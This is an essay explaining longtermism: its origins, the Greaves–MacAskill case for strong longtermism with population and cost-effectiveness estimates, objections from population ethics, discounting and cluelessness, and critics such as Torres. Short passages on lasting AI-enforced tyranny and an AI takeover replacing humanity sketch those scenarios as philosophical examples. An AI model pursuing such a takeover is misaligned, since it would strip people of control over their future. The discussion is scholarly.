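# Longtermism as an ideology: the critique and what it means for AI safety

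## What longtermism is and how it entered the AI debate

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord named the view around 2017. It has since become central to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find how money and time can do the most good. It has also motivated work on the risk of human extinction, including the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and kills everyone.

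Longtermism holds that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vast numbers of them, and that present choices can help or harm them. Its advocates think this duty to future people has been neglected, and one of them, Benjamin Todd, has suggested that the view may prove to be one of effective altruism's most important discoveries. The intellectual historian Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea, quoted Todd's remark in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an article in the American magazine Current Affairs in July 2021. Torres argued instead that longtermism is “an immensely dangerous ideology”, akin to a secular religion, and that it lies behind much of the talk of extinction by AI. Later that year, in the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres called it “quite possibly the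 most dangerous secular belief system in the world today”.

### The view and its stronger form

For years the philosophers who held these ideas had no common word for them. In *'Longtermism'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) distinguished a general concern that long-run outcomes go well from the stronger view that they should concern us most. In November 2021 he added the wording he would use in his next book, which defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key moral priority.

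The change of article makes a large practical difference. A government that accepted longtermism might build pandemic defences that will outlast its voters while still spending most of its budget on schools and hospitals. If it accepted strong longtermism, it would have to judge its most important decisions mainly by their effects centuries and millennia from now.

MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the strong version in an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They wrote there that short-run effects “act as little more than tie-breakers”. They stated one thesis about value and another about duty. The first concerns which action is best *ex ante*, meaning best given what the person choosing can know beforehand. The second concerns what that person ought to do. A reader can accept the first and reject the second, for instance because she thinks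 morality permits people to favour their own children and contemporaries.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Longtermism*, applies the word more loosely, to a set of ethical views about protecting and improving the long-run future. Torres uses it more narrowly. In Current Affairs, Torres distinguishes longtermism from long-term thinking, which Torres endorses and takes to mean that we should care equally about people whenever they live, and should make sacrifices now to spare later generations the worst of climate change. On Torres's account, longtermists go further and want intelligent life from Earth to fulfil its “potential” in the cosmos. Torres takes this to include colonising space, replacing humanity with a superior “posthuman” species and running computer simulations full of happy minds. None of that appears in MacAskill's definition, so the two sides often argue about different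 things while using the same word.

Much of the argument also depends on the term *existential risk*, which the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2002 for a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it, while a war or famine that killed billions would not if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom described even the breakdown of global civilisation as “a potentially recoverable setback” from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to research on such risks, applied the same test in 2020 when he said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a “runaway scenario”, in which warming feeds on itself without limit. Torres's essay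 in Current Affairs opens with that remark.

Longtermists work on existential risk, but they also look for "trajectory changes", lasting improvements in how civilisation goes while it survives. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery in the nineteenth century. He thinks abolition was not inevitable and is unlikely to be undone.

### Neighbouring movements and fields

Effective altruism is older and broader than longtermism. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP, traces its roots to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that since anyone would agree it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, and distance should make no difference, people in rich countries should give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, launched GiveWell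 to measure how much good charities do. Two years later MacAskill and Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income. Global poverty remains one of the movement's three main causes, along with factory farming and global catastrophic risk. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a newspaper column of October 2026, Singer reports that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell expects this money to save over 340,000 lives. Someone who gives only to these charities is an effective altruist and need not hold any view about the far future.

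The rationalist community grew up online, and later in the San Francisco Bay Area, around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could wipe out humanity. Many rationalists are also effective altruists, but rationalism has a different stated purpose. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal describes it as an effort to help people overcome their biases, think more clearly and debate better. Those goals don't require giving future generations any special weight.

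AI safety and AI ethics are fields of work that both include people of many moral outlooks. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. AI ethics is research and policy on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In a well-known example of AI ethics work from 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Some researchers' concerns span both fields. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk and is affiliated with the University of Cambridge, worries most about AI's power to worsen mass surveillance and inequality of wealth, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re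 wrong*.

People can also hold either longtermism or worry about AI without the other. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that faster economic growth is a top moral priority because it will make future generations richer. Someone who shares that long view and expects AI to raise growth has a reason to want AI sooner. The effective accelerationists, a loose group in Silicon Valley, want it sooner. According to Farsight, a magazine about futures studies, they agree with effective altruists that technology can either fulfil or destroy humanity's long-term potential, but disagree about whether to speed it up or slow it down. Other long-term projects have nothing to do with AI. Hill (2026), in *A Library to Die For*, writes about an artwork in Oslo for which authors hand over manuscripts that will stay secret until 2114. Her publisher, the Long Now Foundation, often appears on lists of longtermist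 organisations.

Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, fears AI for reasons that do not depend on longtermism. Hinton, a computer scientist with a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that in September 2026 he told a BBC interviewer it was “not unreasonable” to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Extinction on that timescale would kill people who are alive today, so one can want to prevent it without considering people not yet born.

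### From Bostrom's papers to September 2026

Concern for distant descendants is much older than the word "longtermism". The oral constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy requires leaders to consider future generations when they make decisions. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) brought the loss of all future people into modern moral argument.

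Bostrom quantified that concern in “Astronomical Waste” (2003), where he estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. Torres, in Current Affairs, cites a figure of 10²³ biological humans. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should care more about whether humanity survives to expand into space than about how soon it does so. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which later received large sums from Tallinn and Elon Musk. “Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority” (2013) put reducing existential risk ahead of other altruistic aims and warned against frittering resources away on “feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy”. In a 2015 book on effective altruism, Singer called this harsh language for donations to the global poor.

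AI moved to the centre of the discussion over the same period. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warnings about AI to a wide readership, and Musk endorsed it. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another organisation Tallinn had helped to found. Tallinn puts AI first because he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals would make all the other risks easier to manage, and Torres reports that many longtermists share this reasoning. Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP for The Standard's explainer that philosophers such as MacAskill were thinking about the future of humanity as worries about AI grew, and that longtermism then “came to play a very central role” in effective altruism. Yudkowsky's warnings and Bostrom's book both came before the word “longtermism”.

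In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Critics, some of them inside the movement, immediately objected to this kind of calculation. In *against longtermism*, Masrani (2020) responded to Greaves and MacAskill's draft, complaining that “fiddling with the numbers” could squash funding for any charitable cause and fearing that longtermism might destroy effective altruism. Torres's two essays brought the dispute to a general audience in 2021.

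MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) became a bestseller. Musk called it “a close match for my philosophy”. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* found in it a blend of “wild-eyed techno-optimism and utopianism” that appeals to the rich of Silicon Valley. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of effective altruism, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future of Humanity Institute also closed in 2024, according to Science and Culture Today's *As an Approach to Ethics, Longtermerism Makes No Sense* (2026).

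Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, returned the dispute to the front pages in September 2026. The 27-year-old researcher accused AI companies of “gambling with our lives” in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the US Defense Department then posted the slogan “Americanism, not effective altruism”. Singer replied that the administration had taken offence at one part of effective altruism, its concern with catastrophes that would leave no future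 generations.

### The critics and their charges

Scholars had criticized longtermism for several years before politicians took an interest, and they did so for different reasons. Torres, a former visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has become harsher with time. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team and now runs an independent research institute, coined the acronym TESCREAL with Torres for a bundle of seven movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, argues that effective altruists and longtermists do nothing to change the political and economic institutions that produce the harms they deplore. Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp, who both work on existential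 risk, object that a small and unrepresentative group has defined the field around one techno-utopian vision. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk.

Between them, these critics and others press three charges:

- Longtermism is unscientific, because its advocates rely on probabilities and population figures that nobody can test.
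- It is utopian, because they hold out an immense and blissful future for whose sake almost any present sacrifice could look justified.
- It is ideological, because it flatters and serves the wealthy people who pay for it and shields their priorities from dissent.

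## The moral case for giving the far future great weight

All three charges target a conclusion that longtermists reach by a short argument. Greaves and MacAskill give its fullest statement in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued as a working paper in June 2021. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, published the current version as the second of 31 chapters by supporters and critics of the view. The figures below come from the 2021 paper. The argument has four steps:

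1. A person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. The future may contain vastly more people than the present.
3. Some choices open to us now can change how well those people's lives go, or whether they live at all.
4. So in our most important choices, effects on the far future outweigh effects on the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill count everything more than about a hundred years away as the far future. Their thesis about value is that, in the most important decisions we face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They have only a few decisions in mind, chiefly how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard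 arguments establish only this minimal view. A more expansive longtermism, on which the far future should guide a much wider range of choices, needs further support.

Greaves and MacAskill quantify the argument using two assumptions that they later try to relax. The first is that options should be ranked by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The second is totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater its total well-being, so adding happy people makes it better.

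### How many people there might be

The future population depends on how long civilisation lasts and how many people it can support at once. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry. Three of them include digital minds among the people, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
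| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody knows which scenario is closest to the truth, but expected value is an average weighted by probability, and the largest scenarios dominate it. A 50 percent chance that no future people will exist only halves the expected number. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They know that many readers will distrust a result that depends on tiny chances of galactic settlement, so they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ lives and with 10¹⁴, a figure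 that excludes space settlement and digital minds.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity lasts for a billion years with ten billion people in each century, which also gives an expected 10¹⁴ future people. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, put 10¹⁴ at about 10,000 future people for everyone alive today.

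Bostrom's figures are much larger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. He multiplied the supercluster's roughly 10¹³ stars by the 10⁴² operations a second that an advanced civilisation might get from each, then divided by the 10¹⁷ operations a second he thought enough to match a human brain. With biological humans only, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second. His 2013 paper gave a figure of 10¹⁶ lives without any space travel, assuming Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time.

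Bostrom nevertheless put survival ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. He calculated that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

Some philosophers argue that a billion more habitable years do not show that the expected number of future people is very large. Wilkinson cites Thorstad's version of this argument in *How to neglect the long term*, but finds a reply by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell persuasive. The expected number depends largely on whether the risk of extinction will ever fall to a very low level. Longtermists call the hypothesis that it will the "time of perils".

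### From numbers to priorities

Suppose that the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, and that some project would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10⁸, so the project is worth 100 million lives in expectation. The project will almost certainly make no difference, and its expected value comes entirely from the one-in-a-million chance that it prevents extinction.

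Greaves and MacAskill compare such projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $400 billion, so anyone who accepts the calculation should prefer the project if it costs less than that. The table gives their estimates of the expected number of lives that each extra $100 would save or add. For bednets, the figure is 0.025, counting only near-term benefits.

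| Use of $100 | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger population estimates, all three uses beat bednets. On the smallest, only AI does, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. If both the chance of catastrophe and the share prevented were 0.001 percent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets would. They think that combination of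 numbers is unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. So for a reader who sets aside space settlement and digital minds, these examples support strong longtermism only if the guesses about AI are roughly right.

The calculation also requires our influence to last, but most effects of most actions seem to fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states," which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would be very unlikely to evolve again. A world under the permanent control of a superintelligent AI would be another. If the world might soon enter one of these states, a small influence now could have effects that last as long as the state does.

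### Discounting lives because they come later

Economists routinely discount future benefits, often for reasons that longtermists accept. An extra dollar does less good for future people if they are richer than we are. A benefit planned for the year 3000 is also worth less if there may be nobody to receive it, and the expected number of future people already reflects that chance. Pure time preference goes further and gives a person's happiness or pain less weight simply because it comes later.

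Even a small rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument. At 1 percent a year, the whole future of a population that stayed the same size forever would count for only as much as a hundred years of that population today. At that rate, and assuming ten billion people a century, the estimate of 100 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk falls to about 0.004, far fewer than bednets save for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill therefore call a zero rate "near-essential" to their case.

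Most moral philosophers support impartiality between times. Wilkinson lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among its defenders. Their main reason for rejecting a discount on future lives is clear when the discount is applied from the past. A Roman two thousand years ago who used an annual rate of 1 percent could have judged the death of one contemporary worse than the deaths of 400 million people today. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic economists who specialise in discounting, 38 percent endorsed a zero rate.

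The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the most serious argument for a positive rate of pure time preference. If every later generation counts equally, and investment makes each of them richer, people now alive may have to save nearly everything they earn. Parfit replied that we should limit the sacrifice directly. We can say that no generation must give up more than a certain amount without also saying that a child's pain matters less in the year 3000. This reply seems right about value, but it moves the dispute from the first step of the argument to how much morality can demand.

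### Whether it is good to add happy people

If humanity died out, the 10¹⁴ people in the example would never exist, so they would not suffer or feel deprived. Many people therefore doubt that their absence would be a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On such views, which philosophers call person-affecting, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, in the spirit of such a view, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral".

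On person-affecting views, the deaths of people now alive are still bad. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He thought a person-affecting utilitarian should treat preventing extinction as very important but weigh it against reducing poverty, hunger and disease. If she thought some people now alive might live to benefit from space settlement, she would also have a reason to speed up technological development.

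The best-known difficulty for person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that leaves dangerous waste in the ground, and three centuries later the waste leaks and shortens thousands of lives. Under the safer policy, people would have taken different jobs, met different partners and had children at different times. After three centuries, hardly anyone who exists under one policy would have existed under the other. The victims' lives are short but worth living, and under the safer policy they would never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, the cheap policy was therefore not worse for any of them, yet almost everyone thinks the government did something wrong.

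Defenders of the person-affecting idea can loosen it. On "wide" versions, we treat the people in two possible futures as if they were the same individuals and prefer the future in which they fare better. This handles the buried waste example but still gives no reason to create additional people. Greaves and MacAskill reject "narrow" versions, on which futures with different people cannot be compared at all, because we could not then call a future of widespread misery worse than one of prosperity.

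The philosopher John Broome described a logical problem with neutrality about extra people. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or a child with an even better life. If adding a happy child makes the world neither better nor worse, the childless outcome is exactly as good as each of the other two. Those two must then be equally good, yet one is plainly better. A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that the childless outcome is not comparable with the others, rather than equally good, but this leaves many important choices without a clear answer. Katie Steele discusses neutrality in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

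Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives are not neutral about creating miserable ones. A couple who knew that any child of theirs would live in constant agony would have a strong moral reason not to conceive, but few people would say that a couple who knew their child would be happy had a duty to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. If 1 percent of the 10¹⁴ future lives would be miserable, then a trillion lives count against humanity's survival, while the other 99 trillion count for nothing in its favour. Someone who accepts the asymmetry in this simple form must conclude that, as far as future people are concerned, it would be better if humanity died out. Most people who find the asymmetry attractive do not want that conclusion. They can avoid it by letting happy lives offset miserable ones, but they then need to explain why happiness can cancel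 misery and yet never count as a gain in its own right.

Parfit showed that totalism, too, has a consequence that is hard to accept, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a well-being of 100, for a total of a trillion. Ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.2 each, have a total of two trillion, so a totalist must call their world better. A longtermist can soften this by saying that an extra life improves the world only if its quality is above some threshold. The far future would still be as important if most future people lived well. Every known theory of population ethics has at least one consequence that many people find hard to believe, so neither side can win the argument just by showing that the other's theory has one.

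### Setiya on why extinction is bad

The philosopher Kieran Setiya brought the dispute over extra lives to a wider public in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), his Boston Review review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. According to City Journal, an American conservative magazine, Setiya finds it natural to think that an event that killed 99 percent of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. MacAskill thinks extinction would be far worse because it would also prevent all later lives.

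With eight billion people alive, an event that killed 99 percent of them would leave 80 million survivors. If we count only deaths, extinction is about 1 percent worse than that. If we also count 10¹⁴ future lives and assume that the survivors would rebuild, the additional loss from extinction is more than a million times as large as the deaths of those 80 million people.

In the part of his review reposted by the website DesPardes, Setiya compares saving a million people today with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 trillion future lives. The gamble is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so longtermists who follow expected value should take it and let the million die. This is horrifying partly because the probability is so small, which raises the separate problem of fanaticism. But many readers would still refuse if letting a million people die now were certain to result in 8 million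 extra happy people living in the year 3000. They would then be objecting to the idea that creating a person is as good as saving one.

Longtermists reply that the intuition about 99 percent may come from failing to imagine what follows. If the survivors' descendants went on to flourish for a million years, their lives seem to have been worth something, and it seems strange to leave them out when we judge how bad extinction would have been. The reply has some force, but it does not establish totalism. A person can want humanity to continue because she loves music, science and family life and wants them to go on. That gives her a strong reason to prevent extinction, but the reason is no stronger if the future would hold 10⁴⁵ people rather than 10¹⁴. She would put extinction among the worst things that could happen, and would still have to weigh preventing it against the needs of people alive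 now. Setiya's objection therefore weakens the multiplication in the longtermist argument much more than it weakens the ordinary belief that extinction would be terrible.

### Duties to people now alive

A person can accept the thesis about value without accepting the thesis about duty, since most people think they owe more to their own children and society than to people living thousands of years from now.

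One way to represent this is to give our contemporaries extra weight. On the smallest population estimate, $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. Someone would have to value a contemporary 4,000 times as highly as a far-future person for the two kinds of spending to do equal good. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible form of partiality goes that far. Their answer is convincing only to someone who accepts their AI figures, because on the same population estimate pandemic spending does less good than bednet spending even without extra weight for contemporaries.

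We may not always have a duty to do what is best, so Greaves and MacAskill add a separate argument about what we ought to do. They argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. Our most important decisions, they say, meet all three conditions. They compare this to wartime, when people may lose their ordinary freedom to consume luxuries or live with their families. The argument is strongest for a donor who has already set aside money for charity and only has to choose where it goes. It is less secure as an account of how much a person or a society must give up in total. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

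In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that when the stakes are high, moral prohibitions and personal freedoms tend to become insignificant, so that we ought simply to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 version is more cautious because it leaves room for absolute prohibitions. Mogensen's second objection applies to both versions. If our choices determine which people will exist, the future people who benefit from a good choice are different from those who would have lived after a bad one. We may then have made the world better without having owed it to anyone to do so. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would cancel our obligation to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, which they consider clearly wrong. A critic could reply that we have a duty not to damage the future but no duty to make it as good as possible. Charlotte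 Unruh's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* argues against a duty of the second kind.

Others object to adding up tiny benefits. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 given to AI safety raises each future person's chance of being spared a catastrophe by about one in a trillion. A child who sleeps under a bednet gains far more. According to non-aggregative theories of morality, no number of such weak claims can outweigh one child's claim to be saved. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we accept other duties despite tiny benefits to each individual, such as voting, cutting one's carbon footprint or, for a Briton in the Second World War, deciding to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of these involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown non-aggregative theories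 to be clearly mistaken, and that longtermists should argue against those theories directly instead of trying to accommodate them.

### What remains without totalism

Much of the longtermist case does not assume that extra happy people make the world better. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, identifies the version that avoids this assumption. It holds the size of the future population roughly fixed and concerns how well those people will live. If 10¹⁴ people will exist whatever we do, a choice that spares them all from tyranny matters a great deal, and someone who is neutral about creating happy people can agree.

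Greaves and MacAskill use superintelligent AI as their example. Suppose an authoritarian state builds it first and gains enough of a lead to dominate the world. Its leader could use an AI police force to prevent rebellion and an AI army to rule out a coup. He could then pass power to an AI successor designed to share his goals. The successor would not age and could copy itself, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does. The population could be enormous, since a ruler with almost any ambition has uses for a large workforce. Even if human life is on balance bad, preventing this outcome would improve the future by making the lives in it less bad. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has an especially strong reason to prevent futures full of suffering.

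Other parts of the case fail under some moral views. If extra happy lives have no value, searching for the remaining undetected large asteroids is worthwhile only for the sake of the people an impact would kill or injure. The 10¹⁴ people who might have lived later add nothing to the value of the search. A narrow person-affecting view removes even the case against lasting tyranny, unless it makes an exception for lives that are worse than no life at all. Someone who agrees with Mogensen can think a free future is much better than a tyrannical one but deny that we owe it to future people to bring it about.

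An AI takeover is harder to classify. In Bostrom's classic scenario, the AI settles the stars, perhaps with a workforce made up almost entirely of machines. If those machines are conscious, a large population exists with or without a takeover, and the quality of its lives matters on most moral views. If they feel nothing, a takeover that kills everyone is morally like extinction, and the size of the far-future loss depends on the value of adding happy people. *The logic of effective altruism* observes that if intelligent machines killed every living human, those deaths would be only a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom associate with the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. An uncomfortable implication of totalism is that, if the machines that replaced us were conscious and lived well, a strict totalist might find little to regret beyond those deaths.

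Longtermists have begun to argue for broader aims. Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, rejects the rule on the ground that many actions can improve the long-term future without reducing existential risk. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or nearly worthless. If many lie in between, it also matters which of them we get.

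Greaves and MacAskill name three parts of their argument that they consider more vulnerable than population ethics: the estimates of how much good any particular project would do, cluelessness about long-run effects, and the worry that expected value gives too much weight to tiny probabilities.

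## Whether the far future can be predicted well enough to guide action

A reader can accept every moral premise in the longtermist argument and still doubt that anyone knows enough to act on it. She may think nobody can tell whether an act will help or harm people in the far future. She may expect any benefit to fade, or distrust an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Or she may think humanity will face such high risks in every later century that surviving this one would gain us little.

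### Cluelessness

The priest Max Tremmel reported that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story to show how badly an act with good immediate effects can turn out. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are almost always in Kühberger's position, because the unknown later effects of our actions are far larger than the effects we can foresee.

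Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) illustrates the difficulty with an everyday example. Someone helps an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, and they delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that evening. A few seconds' difference changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is also an effect of helping the old lady.

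These effects don't shrink with time, and Greaves argues they don't cancel out. If each one is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Ten thousand effects of equal size typically leave a net effect about 80 times as large as a single one. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

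Greaves thinks we can still choose sensibly in such a case. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the old lady's safe crossing makes helping the better choice. Lenman objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of one half when you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth when you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that restricted versions of a principle can hold even if the general version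 fails. We all rely on a restricted version when we give even odds on a coin we know nothing about.

The harder cases are those where we have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness and gives the example of bednets. A child saved from malaria by a net may live another 60 years and have children, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. If the population does grow, that may strain the environment or speed up invention. Foreign charity may also weaken the pressure on governments to run good health services. Any of these effects might outweigh the benefit to the child, and the arguments on the two sides aren't symmetric, so assigning them even odds would be arbitrary.

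Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen combines this with the "maximality rule", under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability assignment in the range. He applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. But if the far future matters as much as longtermists think, almost all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from remote effects, such as a tiny change in the risk of extinction. Some reasonable probability assignment will presumably make giving to the Against Malaria Foundation slightly worse in that respect. The rule then permits a donor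 who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity.

Mogensen doubts that longtermists can escape the problem of prediction by working on the far future directly, because nobody can observe whether such projects achieve their ultimate aim. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) describes a case where even the direction of the effect is disputed. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord is among those who think that researching this technology would be a bad idea.

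A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, replies that a rational person always has a single best estimate, however shaky. Mogensen also reports an awkward consequence of the maximality rule. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 30 to 70 percent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, yet the rule permits you to decline each in turn. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, suggests instead that the trouble with these estimates is that they are fragile and would change a great deal if we thought or learned more. That would be a reason to investigate before spending. By contrast, *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs and warns that they could leave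 us clueless about the long-term future.

Greaves doubts how deep the problem goes. Choosing a career, having a child and going to war all involve strong reasons on both sides and no formula for weighing them. Most people make such decisions anyway, and we would think someone who froze at every one was unwell. Mogensen says he cannot prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is as wide as his argument requires, and he is inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists.

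Cluelessness about the long-term effects of our actions threatens the claim that the far future should guide our choices, but it doesn't support spending money on malaria instead. A critic who raises this problem and still prefers bednets must appeal to something other than total consequences, such as a duty to help people whose needs we can see.

### Influence that fades

Someone might know which way an act will push the future and still doubt that the effect will last. The record of forecasting gives some reason for doubt. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance, without reaching it, about five years out. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

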